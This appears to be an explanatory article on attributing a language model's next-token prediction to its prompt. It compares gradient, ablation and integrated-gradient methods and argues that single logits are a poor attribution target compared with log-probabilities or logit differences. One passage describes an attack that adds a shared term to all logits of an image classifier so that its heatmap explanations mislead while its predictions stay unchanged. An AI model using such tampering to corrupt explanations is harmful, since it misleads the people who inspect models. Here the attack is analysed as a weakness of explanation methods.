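# Why a language model prefers one word over another: attributing a single logit, a difference of two logits, or the whole predictive distribution

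## From context to next word: logits, probabilities and attribution

A language model continues a text one piece at a time. Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from ___", it assigns a probability to every word it could write next, and one of those words becomes the continuation. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave this prompt to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and got "barking". We can ask why the model wrote "barking", why it wrote "barking" rather than "crying", or what in the prompt shapes the prediction as a whole. Each question concerns a different quantity in the model, and a word in the prompt can have a large effect on one quantity but little effect on another.

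In this prompt, common methods for explaining the choice of "barking" on its own usually give the highest score to "from", the word just before the gap. This is reasonable, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", which rules out most of the vocabulary. But it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying", which also ends in "-ing". When Yin and Neubig compared the two, the word that favoured "barking" was "dog".

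### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (In the examples below, every word is a single token.) A model of the GPT type first looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Attention blocks carry information from earlier positions to later ones, feed-forward blocks transform the vector at each position separately, and both add their output to the vector already there.

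After the last layer, the model predicts the next word from only the final hidden state, y, which is the vector at the last position ("from" in the example). "dog" can affect the prediction only through attention, because no other part of the network moves information between positions.

From y to the scores is a single multiplication. In the notation of Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*,

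z = Wy

where W is the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z is the list of logits. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding row with y: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. "Barking" therefore gets a high logit when y points roughly along the row for "barking". Training fixes the rows, and the prompt affects a logit only by changing y.

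A logit can be any number, negative ones included. To get probabilities the model applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting list of probabilities, one for each possible next token, is the predictive distribution. For example, suppose the vocabulary held only "barking", "crying" and "barks", and that after the prompt about the dog their logits were 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

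The network outputs probabilities, and a separate rule then picks the word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, the model in the example would write "crying" about three times in ten from the same prompt and hidden state. The prompt can explain the logits and probabilities, but not why the model wrote "crying" on one run and not on another. The chosen token is then added to the input and the model runs again, so later words depend on the model's earlier output as well as on the user's text.

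### Logit gaps are log probability ratios

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits in the example multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Logits therefore have no absolute scale, as Ferrando and colleagues note, so a logit of 1.79 can't be interpreted without knowing the others.

The gap between two logits does have a meaning of its own. Divide one token's probability by another's, and the total in the denominator of the softmax cancels. Taking the natural logarithm leaves

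log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

In the example, the logits of "barking" and "crying" differ by 1.79 − 1.10 = 0.69, the logarithm of 2, so "barking" is twice as probable. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which studies how models choose between two names, uses the same identity to interpret the logit difference as the log-odds of one name over the other. The identity is exact for a vocabulary of any size, and the logits of all other tokens cancel out.

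A logit gap of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as the other. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a study of language models' wrong outputs, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep only cases where the gap exceeds 1, partly because a change in numerical precision alone can shift logit gaps by up to about 0.5. This threshold would exclude the invented example, whose gap is 0.69.

Probability is a less consistent measure of influence, because equal changes to a logit can change it by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In the example, adding 2 to the logit of "barking" raises its probability from 0.6 to about 0.92. The same addition would raise a probability of 0.001 to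 only about 0.007.

### Two ways to measure influence

Input attribution scores each input token by how much it matters to a chosen output of the model. There are several families of methods, including some that track how attention mixes information from layer to layer, but most work uses either a derivative or an ablation.

The derivative method measures the output's sensitivity to a token, which is how fast the output changes when the token's embedding changes very slightly. The software that trains neural networks can compute the derivatives for all input tokens in a single backward pass. In one example that Liu and colleagues timed on an ordinary workstation graphics card, the forward pass that produces the prediction took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds. An embedding has many coordinates, so the raw result for each token is a vector of rates, which the method must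 then reduce to one score.

Ablation removes or blanks a token, runs the model again and compares the outputs. Yin and Neubig replace a token's embedding with zeros and score the token as the output on the full prompt minus the output after the replacement. *DeltaTrace* (2026) applies ablation to long responses by masking chosen prompt tokens and measuring how far the model's score for a stored response falls. Both runs score the same response. If the model wrote a new response to the masked prompt, the change in score would reflect both the masking and the different text.

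Ablation measures an actual change, which the derivative only approximates, but it takes one extra run per token. This is practical for a prompt of six words. The prompts that Tan and colleagues take from GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, average 12,374 tokens, so explaining a single output token by blanking each prompt token in turn would take more than twelve thousand runs on average.

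Each measurement can mislead in a different way. A derivative describes only how the output responds to very small changes around the actual input, a limit that Liu and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. The output may have levelled off with respect to a token, so that small changes to the token's embedding have no effect even though deleting the token would change the output a lot. Researchers call this saturation, and Ferrando and colleagues list it among the known faults of simple gradient methods.

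An ablated prompt is an odd text, possibly unlike any in the model's training data, and this oddity may cause some of the change in output. The choice of blank is also somewhat arbitrary. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for the vectors inside a model, and they find an average value slightly more principled.

Ablation can also miss a token's influence when the input is redundant. If a prompt mentions the dog twice and either mention is enough, blanking either one alone changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda work through the equivalent case for two model components joined by an OR gate, where corrupting either one alone leaves the output unchanged. When tokens are redundant, an unchanged output therefore doesn't prove that a token has no influence, although it is commonly read that way.

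### The attribution target

Both measurements require an attribution target, the quantity whose derivative or change is measured. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares attribution methods that all work backward from a single number at the output, and it warns that the choice of number matters. In GPT-2, for example, raw logits can be around −100. Some methods divide the target into shares, one per input, that add up to the target. When the target is a raw logit of −100, these methods divide up an offset that softmax ignores. The paper avoids this by first subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, or by using a logit difference where there is a natural alternative word.

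In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested whether the choice of target only rescales the attribution scores or also changes how they rank the input tokens. Nguyen ran 120 questions from a public question-answering set through OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. The scores came from Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives along a straight path from an all-zero input to the real one. Nguyen kept the model, the method and the explained token fixed and changed only the target, using the token's logit, then its log-probability, then its probability.

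The rankings of the prompt tokens differed. The rankings for probability and log-probability had a correlation of only 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranking for the raw logit was somewhat closer to both, with a correlation of 0.62 with the probability ranking and 0.57 with the log-probability ranking.

The size of these disagreements deserves some caution. At any one input, the derivative of a probability equals the derivative of its logarithm times the probability. That factor is the same for every input token, so a plain derivative would rank the tokens identically for both targets. The low figure of 0.47 presumably arises largely because the probability changes along the path used in Integrated Gradients. Noise may also contribute. The method's scores should add up to the total change in the target, but in a separate test on the same model, Nguyen found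 a median discrepancy of 47 percent of that change, even with 200 steps along the path. The gap between logit and log-probability has a firmer basis, because a log-probability depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, so its derivative differs from that of a single logit.

Similar effects appear when researchers intervene inside a model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, in which the researchers replaced outputs of feed-forward blocks and measured the effect at each token position. The last token of the subject's name looked more important when they measured the effect with probability than when they used the logit difference.

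A complete attribution question also specifies which inputs can receive credit. For Nguyen's prompts, with every token eligible, the model's earlier output received 29 percent of the attribution, the user's question 25 percent, the system prompt 10 percent, and the chat template's formatting tokens the rest. A reader who assumed that the scores covered only the prompt would misinterpret them. This problem does not arise in the dog example, because the model has not written anything yet.

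For "why barking?", the usual target is the logit of "barking". For "why barking rather than crying?", it is the logit of "barking", the target word, minus the logit of "crying", the foil. Explaining the whole prediction requires a target that isn't tied to a single token. Liu and colleagues build one from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the distribution reacts to small changes in y. They also offer a target for the model's confidence, meaning how sharply the distribution peaks. Inseq, a toolkit for attribution in text generation, lets users choose which function to attribute, and its *Step Functions* documentation includes a logit difference credited to Yin and Neubig.

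### Two input words and three candidates

To compare targets by hand, we also need to know how the words of the prompt affect the logits in the invented example. We give "from" and "dog" each a strength, a single number that stands in for all the coordinates of the word's embedding. The last two columns of the table show how fast each logit changes as the strength of "from" or "dog" increases.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Rate for "from" | Rate for "dog" |
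|---|---|---|---|---|
| barking | 1.79 | 0.6 | +3 | +2 |
| crying | 1.10 | 0.3 | +3 | 0 |
| barks | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | +2 |

The rates simplify and exaggerate what a fluent English reader would expect. "From" takes an "-ing" form, so it raises "barking" and "crying" equally and lowers "barks". "Dog" raises both "barking" and "barks" and leaves "crying" unchanged.

These rates are derivatives, so they hold for small changes in the strength of "from" while the other words of the prompt, including "stop", stay fixed. Strengthening "from" by 0.1 moves the logits of "barking", "crying" and "barks" to 2.09, 1.40 and −0.10. In a real network the rates would change as the input moved further, so the table doesn't show what the model would do if "from" were missing.

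## Measuring how the input tokens move a single logit

To answer "why barking?", we attribute the logit of "barking" to the prompt by scoring each word for how strongly it moves that logit. Liu and colleagues call their version of this score Semantic Scope. It is one of a family of gradient methods that began with image classifiers, where researchers used derivatives to find which parts of a picture drove the classification.

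### From a Jacobian to one score per token

Suppose the embedding of "dog" shifts very slightly. The shift passes through the layers and changes the final hidden state y, which in turn changes the logits. If xₜ is the embedding at position t, the Jacobian at that position is the matrix

Jₜ = ∂y / ∂xₜ

The entry of Jₜ in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of y changes as coordinate j of the embedding increases. When the embedding shifts by a small vector δ, y changes by approximately Jₜδ. This first-order approximation treats the change in y as linear in δ.

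Every position has its own Jacobian, so two mentions of a dog in one prompt would get separate scores. Each Jacobian covers all the routes from its token to y. Attention can carry information about "dog" to the last position directly, or through a later word whose vector already contains it. The last token, "from", has an extra route, because its embedding also reaches the end by plain addition. Ferrando and colleagues write this direct contribution to the logits as a separate term. It may partly explain why the token just before the gap so often ranks first.

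Most of what Jₜ describes is irrelevant to "barking". The logit of "barking" is the dot product of y with w, the unembedding row for "barking", so a change in y affects this logit only as far as the change points along w. Projecting the change in y onto w gives

change in logit ≈ wᵀJₜδ

where the superscript ᵀ means that w is written as a row. The product wᵀJₜ is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the embedding. By the chain rule, it is the gradient of the logit with respect to that embedding, or gₜ for short. Semantic Scope takes the length of this gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

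scoreₜ = ‖wᵀJₜ‖ = ‖gₜ‖

For example, suppose embeddings had only two coordinates and the gradient at "dog" were (1.2, 1.6). Its length is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2. Shifting the embedding by (0.06, 0.08), a step of length 0.1 along the gradient, raises the logit by 1.2 × 0.06 + 1.6 × 0.08 = 0.2. The opposite step lowers it by 0.2. A step of (0.08, −0.06) has the same length but is perpendicular to the gradient, so to first order it does not change the logit.

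### Why the length is the largest possible change

In this example, no step of length 0.1 can change the logit by more than 0.2. Liu and colleagues prove the general result. Take any shift δ no longer than some small number ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

gₜ · δ ≤ ‖gₜ‖ ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖gₜ‖

It remains to find a shift that reaches this bound. Choose δ = εgₜ / ‖gₜ‖, which has length ε and points along the gradient. The dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so

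gₜ · δ = ε‖gₜ‖² / ‖gₜ‖ = ε‖gₜ‖

The largest first-order change in the logit is therefore ε times the score. Since ε is the same for every token, the score ranks the tokens by how far a shift of fixed size could move the logit.

Typical shifts and worst-case shifts rank the tokens in the same order. A random shift of length ε typically changes the logit by about ε‖gₜ‖ / √d, where d is the number of coordinates, because almost every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient. With 2,000 coordinates, that is about one forty-fifth of the maximum, but the factor is the same for every token.

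The more serious limitation is that these shifts don't correspond to any change in the wording. The embedding table holds a finite set of vectors, and a tiny step from "dog" along the gradient doesn't reach any of them. Replacing "dog" with "cat" is a much larger step in a different direction, and the proof doesn't bound its effect.

The ranking also depends on how we measure size. A shift of length 0.1 is a bigger relative change to a short embedding than to a long one. Ferrando and colleagues' general form of the gradient score also allows other measures of a vector's length, which can reverse the order of two tokens. For example, a gradient of (3, 0) is longer than one of (2, 2) by the ordinary measure (3 against 2.83), but shorter if we add up the absolute values (3 against 4).

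### One backward pass for the whole prompt

Computing the full Jacobian would be slow. It takes d backward passes, one for each coordinate of y, because a backward pass differentiates a single number. Semantic Scope needs only the vector-Jacobian product wᵀJₜ, which takes one pass.

The saving comes from the order of multiplication. The network is a chain of layers, so its Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians. The backward pass multiplies the row w at the output by the last layer's Jacobian, which gives another row. It then multiplies that row by the Jacobian of the layer before, and so on down to the embeddings. At each attention block, part of the gradient goes back to every position the block read from, so one backward pass produces gₜ for all the input tokens.

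A programmer only has to define the target's logit, wᵀy, and have the software compute its derivatives. *JacobianScopes*, the code behind the paper's online demonstration, does this with one gradient call, then takes the length of each token's gradient. By default it doesn't score the first two input positions, so "Can" and "you" in the dog prompt would get no score unless the user changed that setting or put two filler tokens in front.

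### Semantic Scope on real prompts

Liu and colleagues apply the score to a few short texts, using the two smallest models of Meta's LLaMA-3.2 family, which have about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In one text, the 1B model predicts a political label for the person described. The score picks out "Columbia" when the target is "liberal" and "the South" when the target is "conservative". They present this as a way to reveal possible political bias in a model.

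A second text resembles a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. In this text, the logit of "truthful" is most sensitive to "deceive", and the logit of "nice" to "argue". Liu and colleagues gave the 3B model a third text, a detective story of about 50 tokens. An aristocrat has died of a wound in the English countryside, the possible weapons are a cleaver, a shovel and a screwdriver, and the model must name the killer. They report that the scores connect each suspect with the relevant clue.

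These cases illustrate the method but don't test it, because Liu and colleagues chose the texts and a reader can guess in advance which words ought to matter. A score can match that guess, and so seem plausible, even if the model relied on something else. To test the "Columbia" result, one could replace the word with the name of another university and check whether the logit of "liberal" falls further than it does after other replacements. Liu and colleagues run ablation benchmarks, but on other texts.

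The length of a gradient also doesn't indicate whether a token raises or lowers a logit. In the system-prompt example, "deceive" has a high score for the logit of "truthful", its near opposite. An instruction not to deceive might well raise that logit, but the score would be just as high if "deceive" lowered it. Similarly, the claim about political bias is supported only if "Columbia" raises the logit of "liberal", and the score measures only how sensitive that logit is to the word.

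### Gradient × input

To recover a sign, we can compare the gradient with the embedding itself. The gradient × input method takes their dot product:

scoreₜ = gₜ · xₜ

This score is a first-order estimate of how much the logit would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, so it approximates the zero-ablation that Yin and Neubig perform directly. A positive score means the embedding pushes the logit up, and a negative score means it pushes the logit down. Ferrando and colleagues describe this step as turning sensitivity into an estimate of importance. The estimate can be far off when the function is curved, because it extends a slope that holds for tiny changes all the way to a zero embedding.

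The *JacobianScopes* software drops the sign again because it multiplies the gradient and the embedding coordinate by coordinate and takes the length of the result, instead of adding up the products. Suppose again that the gradient at "dog" is (1.2, 1.6). If the embedding is (2, 1), the products are 2.4 and 1.6, and the dot product is +4. If the embedding is (−2, 1), the products are −2.4 and 1.6, and the dot product is −0.8. The length is 2.88 in both cases. In a paper, "gradient × input" can therefore mean either the dot product, whose sign indicates a push up or down, or the length, which is only a size.

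### Integrated gradients

Neither the gradient's length nor gradient × input can detect an influence that has levelled off. Suppose raising a token's strength from 0 to 0.5 raises the logit by 4, and raising it further to its actual value of 1 changes nothing. The slope at the actual input is zero, so both methods score the token zero.

Integrated gradients, the method in Nguyen's experiment, deals with this by averaging the slope along the straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. A number α between 0 and 1 marks how far along the path we are:

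scoreₜ = (xₜ − x′ₜ) · ∫₀¹ gₜ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 8 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 4. Multiplying by the distance of 1 gives a score of 4, which is the whole rise in the logit. With several tokens, the scores sum to the difference between the logit at the real input and the logit at the baseline, because the integral adds up every small change in the logit along the path.

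Averaging also smooths out noise. The gradients of deep networks can change erratically between nearby inputs, a problem Ferrando and colleagues list alongside saturation. They mention another remedy, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added.

The path itself is a problem for language models. The usual baseline sets every embedding to zero, so at α = 0.01 the model receives embeddings scaled down to a hundredth of their size. Its training included nothing like these inputs, so there is no reason to expect its gradients there to reflect how it processes a real sentence.

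Liu and colleagues found that, on the "Columbia" text, integrated gradients gave so much of the attribution to the earliest tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out. They then measured the length of each token's gradient at several points along the path. At the real input, the result matched Semantic Scope, as the formula requires. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were largest at the first few positions and shrank roughly exponentially after them. In between, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

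They explain the pattern near the baseline with attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct a large share of their attention to the first tokens of a text, almost regardless of what those tokens are. A softmax makes each attention head's weights add up to one, even when no token is relevant to that head. When the input is nearly blank, no token carries much information, and the first positions receive most of the weight.

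This matters because Liu and colleagues found that gradients near the baseline were large enough to dominate the integral. Normalisation probably contributes to their size. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, current models divide the vector at each position by a measure of its own size before every block. When the vector is close to zero, this division magnifies any small change to it.

From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients perform poorly on language models, and they note that the method takes about 20 times as much computation as Semantic Scope when it samples 20 points on the path. This one text doesn't support so broad a conclusion. They also score each token by the length of its integrated gradient instead of the signed sum, so they lose one of the method's main advantages, which is that the scores add up to the change in the logit. They could also have used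 a baseline other than zero. Ferrando and colleagues cite variants of the method designed for text, and a path closer to real sentences might avoid the worst of the distortion. Still, the diagnosis is a good reason to distrust the common version with an all-zero baseline, especially when its highest scores fall on the opening words of a prompt.

### The scores for "barking"

In the invented example, each word has a single strength, so its gradient is one number and the gradient's length is the absolute value of that number. For the logit of "barking", "from" scores 3 and "dog" scores 2.

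Both rates for "barking" are positive, so dropping the sign doesn't change them. For "barks", the rates are −1 for "from" and +2 for "dog", but the gradient's length gives scores of 1 and 2, which wrongly suggests that both words raise the logit. If both words have a strength of 1, gradient × input gives −1 and 2, which correctly shows that "from" lowers it. Integrated gradients would need the rates at every point between a blank prompt and the real one, but the table has them only for the real one.

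The scores of 3 for "from" and 2 for "dog" are the rates at which each word raises the logit of "barking", and by that measure "from" matters more. They don't show why the model favours "barking" over "crying", because "from" raises the logit of "crying" at the same rate.

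## Why one logit does not settle which word is preferred

Part of an input token's effect on a logit may be the same for every word in the vocabulary, just as "from" raises the logits of "barking" and "crying" equally. Softmax cancels that shared part when it turns the logits into probabilities, but the gradient of a single logit still includes it.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. The added amount doesn't have to be a constant, though. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, let it be any function g of the input x, so that each logit becomes

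z′ᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) + g(x)

For any one input, g(x) is a single number, and it cancels in the softmax just as the 5 did. The old and new models therefore give the same probabilities on every input. Their logit gradients differ:

∇z′ᵢ = ∇zᵢ + ∇g

Since we can choose g freely, we can give the gradient of a logit any value we like without changing a single prediction.

Adding the same vector u to every row of a language model's unembedding matrix changes every logit by u · y, so the model's probabilities stay the same. The size of the change varies with the prompt because y does. If w is the row for "barking", the gradient of its logit changes from wᵀJₜ to (w + u)ᵀJₜ. If u = −w, the new row is all zeros, so the logit for "barking" is 0 for every prompt and every input token gets a Semantic Scope score of 0. The model still gives "barking" a probability of 0.6 after the prompt about the dog.

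Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", and note that much work on explaining image classifiers relies on them. Ablation has the same problem. If we blank "dog" and record the fall in one logit, the result includes the change in g. For tests that delete pixels from an image, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the logit.

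### An attack on image heatmaps

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this freedom to corrupt the explanations of VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They produced the explanations with Grad-CAM, which finds the internal features a class score responds to and shows where they occur in the picture as a heatmap.

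The last pooling layer of VGG19 summarises the picture on a coarse grid. Lerma and Lucas added up all the activations in the top left cell of this grid, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to the logit of every class. The network's output probabilities stayed the same. But heatmaps that used logits to locate a soccer ball or a dog now highlighted the upper left corner, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities didn't change.

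Lerma and Lucas show only a few pictures, but the algebra guarantees that the outputs and the probability gradients stay the same on any picture. Further training wouldn't undo the change either, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero. They suggest that an attacker could plant such a change in a public model to undermine confidence in it, and that users would struggle to notice it because the model would behave as before.

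All the logits could also shift by the same amount without an attacker. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), a paper on a training method that mixes the logits of a weaker and a stronger model, shows that adding the same amount to every logit does not change the loss. The logits can therefore drift together during training without affecting the predictions. Other parts of the training recipe, such as a penalty on large weights, may limit this drift, but the next-word prediction loss does not.

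### Why logit gradients still look informative

If the gradient of a logit can be anything, it is puzzling that heatmaps made from it so often land on the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation. We can treat the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised probability of seeing the picture x together with the class i:

p(x, i) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes p(x, i) sum to one over all pictures and classes. If we divide p(x, i) by its sum over the classes, we get the softmax back, so this interpretation agrees with all the classifier's outputs. Because Z doesn't depend on x, the gradient of zᵢ is also the gradient of log p(x | i), which points in the direction that makes the picture more typical of class i.

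Srinivas and Fleuret call this the implicit density model because ordinary training doesn't require the classifier to learn which pictures are typical. They hypothesize that logit gradients look informative when the implicit model happens to resemble the real distribution of pictures in each class. Adding g to the logits changes which pictures are typical under the implicit model, but not how the network classifies them.

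To test the hypothesis, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a training term that brought the implicit model closer to the data, another had a term that pushed it away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the least relevant pixels, as measured by each network's gradients, and checked how much accuracy the network kept. The networks with the improved implicit model and the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and the one with the worsened implicit model kept the least.

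In a second experiment, they used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's inputs. The gradients of the two best networks identified the pixels irrelevant to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This supports the hypothesis, but it also casts some doubt on using logit gradients to explain a particular model. If another network's gradients identify these pixels better, they probably reflect which pixels belong to the object more than how this network decides.

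Srinivas and Fleuret found that the ordinary network's implicit model assigned higher likelihood to noisy pictures than to real ones, so any resemblance to the data is partial, and they don't know why ordinary training would produce it. They didn't test language models. For a language model, the equivalent claim would be that the logit of "barking" measures how typical a prompt is of texts that continue with "barking". A prompt word could then get a high score by making the text more typical in general, whatever the next word.

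### The gradient of a log-probability

We can avoid the common part by attributing the log-probability of the target word. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, with each word weighted by its probability. So

∇log pᵢ = ∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

If we add g to every logit, the first term gains ∇g. The average gains ∇g as well, because the probabilities sum to one, and the two cancel. For the same reason, we can rewrite the formula as

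∇log pᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ(∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ)

This is a sum of comparisons between the target and every other word, in which probable words count for more.

In the invented example, the rates of "from" for "barking", "crying" and "barks" are 3, 3 and −1. Their weighted average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6, so "from" scores 3 − 2.6 = 0.4 on the log-probability of "barking". For "dog", the average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.4, and the score is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. "From" therefore ranks above "dog" on the single logit, 3 to 2, but below it on the log-probability.

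The order reverses because each word raises "barking" relative to a different competitor. "From" raises it only relative to "barks", which has a probability of 0.1, while "dog" raises it relative to "crying", which has a probability of 0.3.

Adding 5 to all three rates of "from" makes them 8, 8 and 4. The single-logit score of "from" rises from 3 to 8, but the weighted average also rises by 5, from 2.6 to 7.6, so the log-probability score is still 0.4.

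The extra computation is small. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), a study that traces a model's answers back to training documents, gives the same gradient with respect to the final hidden state. It is the target's unembedding row minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. A program can compute this one vector and send it back through the network in a single backward pass, as Semantic Scope does with w.

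### What happens when the model is nearly certain

The weighted average includes the target word itself. Separating it from the others gives

∇log pᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) × (∇zᵢ − Σⱼ αⱼ∇zⱼ)

where the sum now runs over the other words only, and αⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pᵢ) is word j's share of the probability that the target leaves over. In the example, "crying" has a share of 0.75 and "barks" 0.25. The second bracket is then 3 − 2 = 1 for "from" and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for "dog", and multiplying by 1 − 0.6 gives the scores of 0.4 and 0.6 again.

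The gradient of the probability itself has one more factor:

∇pᵢ = pᵢ∇log pᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × (∇zᵢ − Σⱼ αⱼ∇zⱼ)

Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive an equivalent formula in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* and show that a common shift cancels from it too. For "barking", the scores are 0.24 for "from" and 0.36 for "dog".

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at most 0.25. It falls to about 0.001 when the target's probability is 0.001 and to about 0.01 when it is 0.99. The gradient of the log-probability has only the factor 1 − pᵢ, so it doesn't vanish when the target is improbable, but it does vanish as the probability approaches 1. Vanishing near 1 is a form of saturation, where the target is already so probable that small changes to the prompt barely affect its probability.

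For a given prompt, these factors are the same for every input token. Lerma and Lucas also tried log-probabilities in Grad-CAM and saw almost no difference from probabilities, as the formula implies. They did see a difference with a version of Grad-CAM that sums gradients along a path of inputs, where pᵢ changes from point to point.

The shrinking also makes scores hard to compare between prompts, and Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise can easily dominate a gradient that is close to zero. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which passes relevance backward through a language model, gives the shrinking as one reason for staying with logits, since a vanishing gradient at the softmax would leave little relevance to pass on. The paper acknowledges that a method that stops at the logit misses suppressive mechanisms, such as some attention heads in GPT-2 that work against a candidate name.

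The log-odds, log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), avoid this problem. Their gradient is the second bracket, without any factor that depends on the target's probability, so a common shift cancels and confidence doesn't shrink the result. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends the log-odds for this reason for tracing predictions to training examples. The same algebra applies to input tokens. In the dog example, the log-odds of "barking" give "from" a score of 1 and "dog" 1.5.

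In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues save computation by dropping the average and keeping only the target's row, which brings back the single logit. They warn that the average can matter when the model spreads its probability widely or when competing tokens are probable. The factored formula shows that it matters for confident predictions too. However small the leftover probability is, the shares αⱼ still sum to one, so the competitors' average affects the direction of the gradient just as much.

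### Wang and Wang's weighted contrast

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that people who ask why a classifier chose a class usually want to know why it didn't choose the others. Their weighted contrast has the same form as the second bracket. It takes the explanation of the target's logit and subtracts the explanations of the other logits, weighted by the shares αⱼ. They prove that for gradient methods this is equivalent to explaining the probability, up to the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which changes the size of the scores but not their pattern.

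They first tested nine image classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, changing each pixel very slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign. Steps along the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy more than steps along the other gradients they tried. Changes in the logit didn't match changes in the probability or the accuracy.

In a second experiment, Wang and Wang used sets of similar-looking classes, such as 200 species of birds, and kept only images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They ran Grad-CAM once on the logit and once on the probability to mark the pixels that supported or opposed a class. They then kept one kind of pixel, blurred the rest, and measured the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. If the heatmap is right, keeping the supporting pixels should raise this share and keeping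 the opposing pixels should lower it.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the work with their own code. They had to correct an equation, and learned from Wang and Wang that the pixel changes in the first experiment had been three times as large as the paper stated. With these corrections, both experiments gave results similar to the original ones. The table shows the results on birds, where the top class started with a share of about 0.71 and the second class with about 0.29.

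| Class and pixels kept | Wang and Wang, from logit | Wang and Wang, from probability | Eriksson and colleagues, from logit | Eriksson and colleagues, from probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, supporting | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class, opposing | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, supporting | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second class, opposing | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

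The logit's failure is clearest for the second class. In Wang and Wang's data, that class's share rose from 0.29 to about 0.41 whether they kept the pixels that the logit heatmap marked as supporting it or those marked as opposing it. Blurring most of a picture may alone push the share towards one half, because the network's prediction becomes less certain. Even so, the logit heatmap barely separated the two kinds of pixel, while the probability heatmap separated them by more than 0.6.

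Eriksson and colleagues object that this outcome was predictable, because the tests measure probability and one of the two heatmaps comes from the gradient of the probability. The objection is fair, so the experiments can't show that probability is the right target for every purpose, but they do show that the choice of target has a large effect in practice. Wang and Wang also say that logit explanations locate the object better, and that the choice between the two kinds of explanation should depend on the user's aim.

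The advantage also depends on the top class having a strong competitor. When Eriksson and colleagues kept only the images whose second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class began with an average share of 0.985. Keeping the supporting pixels left it at 0.981 with the logit heatmap and 0.979 with the probability heatmap. Keeping the opposing pixels still gave a modest difference, 0.442 against 0.351. The researchers suggest that when the leftover probability is spread over many classes, the explanations of those classes largely cancel out, so there is little to subtract.

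All of this evidence comes from images. Language models are transformers, and when Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, most of the heatmaps made no sense with either target. A method that follows attention through the layers worked better, and with that method the contrast added detail when two classes had similar probabilities. More direct evidence for language models comes from Nguyen, who found that prompt tokens ranked differently when attributing the logit than when attributing the log-probability. This suggests that the normalizing term, which is subtracted from the logit to give the log-probability, can matter in a real model.

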